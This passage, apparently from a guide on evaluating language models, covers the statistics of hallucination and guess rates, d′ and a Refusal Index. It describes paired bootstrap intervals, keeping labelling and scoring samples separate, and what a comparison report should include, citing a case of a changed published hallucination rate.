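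Guess rates have the same problem as non-correct rates. S's rate of 40% comes from 700 unknown questions and L's rate of 60% from 300. If we treat the two measurements as independent, the standard error of the gap is 3.4 points, so the true gap is probably between 13 and 27 points.

Differences in judgement are much harder to establish than differences in guess rates. The gap of 0.14 in *d*′ between S and L has a standard error of 0.15. A test would need about 9,000 questions to detect a true gap of that size four times out of five, compared with about 220 for the gap in guess rates.

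Pan and colleagues tested how many questions their Refusal Index needs to be stable. They drew 50 random subsets of the data at each of several sizes, from 50 to 2,000 questions, and divided the standard deviation of the index by its average. Reaching a ratio of 0.1 took about 25% more questions for the index than for the F-score or the share of attempts that were right, and with small samples the index was clearly less stable than either. Even a ratio of 0.1 is too imprecise for many comparisons. For an index of 0.4, it means a standard error of 0.04, so two models with scores near 0.4 would have to differ by about 0.11 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

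### Resampling the questions

Few of these measures have simple formulas for their standard errors once the tester has estimated what each model knows. A bootstrap works for nearly all of them. It imitates a new test by drawing questions at random from the old one, and for two models it goes like this:

1. Draw 1,000 questions from the 1,000 on the test, allowing repeats. Some questions will appear twice or more and others not at all.
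2. For each question drawn, take the records of both models together.
3. Work out again which questions each model knows, then recalculate the guess rates, *d*′ or any other measure, and the gap between the models.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the interval.

Keeping the two models' records together makes this a paired bootstrap. Both models tend to get hard questions wrong, and that shared effect cancels out of the gap between their error rates. Pairing helps most when comparing two versions of one model. Suppose each version gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 150 of those questions are the same. The standard error of the gap is 1.0 percentage point with pairing, compared with 1.8 if the tester treats the results as two unrelated tests.

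The third step has to include labelling questions as known or unknown, because those labels are themselves estimates. If ten sampled answers decide whether a question is known, each round should also redraw ten answers from those ten, with replacement, and apply the threshold again. A question near the threshold will then count as known in some rounds and unknown in others. An analysis that treats S's 700 unknown questions as fixed leaves out this uncertainty, so its intervals are too narrow. Difficulty levels and fitted curves also need recalculating in each round if they come from the same data. Cacioli computes intervals this way, repeating the whole analysis for each of 2,000 resamples.

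The original estimate should normally fall well inside the resulting interval. If it doesn't, as with Gemma-3-12B's Refusal Index, either there is an error or the redrawn labels are shifting the result. The bootstrap should also draw or leave out each group of near-duplicate questions as a whole. A model that guesses the founding date of one Colombian town will probably guess the dates for the others, so the 119 questions about them provide much less information than 119 unrelated ones.

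### Labelling and scoring with the same answers

A developer comparing two versions of a model also needs separate samples for labelling and scoring. If the samples are the same, the comparison is biased, and no interval will reveal the bias. Suppose a developer collects the 280 questions that S answered wrongly, retrains S and tests it on those 280. Even if the training had no effect, S wouldn't repeat every error. It might decline 56 of the questions this time and get 14 right, leaving 210 wrong answers. The developer would conclude that the training had removed a quarter of the hallucinations, but the test would miss the new errors S would make on questions it had happened to decline or get right the first time.

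Measuring both versions on fresh runs avoids this. If there are only ten answers to each question, a tester can use five for labelling and five for scoring, then swap the halves and average the results. The two-run method with forced answers uses a wrong answer as evidence both that the model guessed and that it didn't know. This doesn't bias the graded guess rate, because the method applies the same standard to every question on the test. Bias arises when the tester selects questions by their results.

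### What to report

Published rates often lack the details needed to run any of these checks. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in September 2026, OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and set-up. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's technical documentation didn't give the number of test items. Chance could easily explain a difference between 4.2% and 2% with 200 items, but probably not with 1,000.

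A report that compares two models should include:

- The four-cell table for each model, in counts, from which readers can calculate any of the rates.
- The full prompts for the ordinary run, the forced run and the grader, with the exact model versions, reasoning settings and number of answers drawn per question.
- The threshold for counting a question as known, and the results at one stricter and one more lenient threshold.
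- A 95% interval for the gap between the models, from a paired bootstrap that repeats the labelling. Separate intervals for each model are less useful, because they can overlap even when the gap is clear.
- An audit of the grader and the answer key for each model, with the number of responses read, the error rate for each grade, and the treatment of partial answers, hedges and blocked questions.
- A rerun of the whole comparison under a second prompt that asks for a different degree of caution. The guess rates will change, but if one model really has better judgement, its lead in *d*′ or the Refusal Index should survive.
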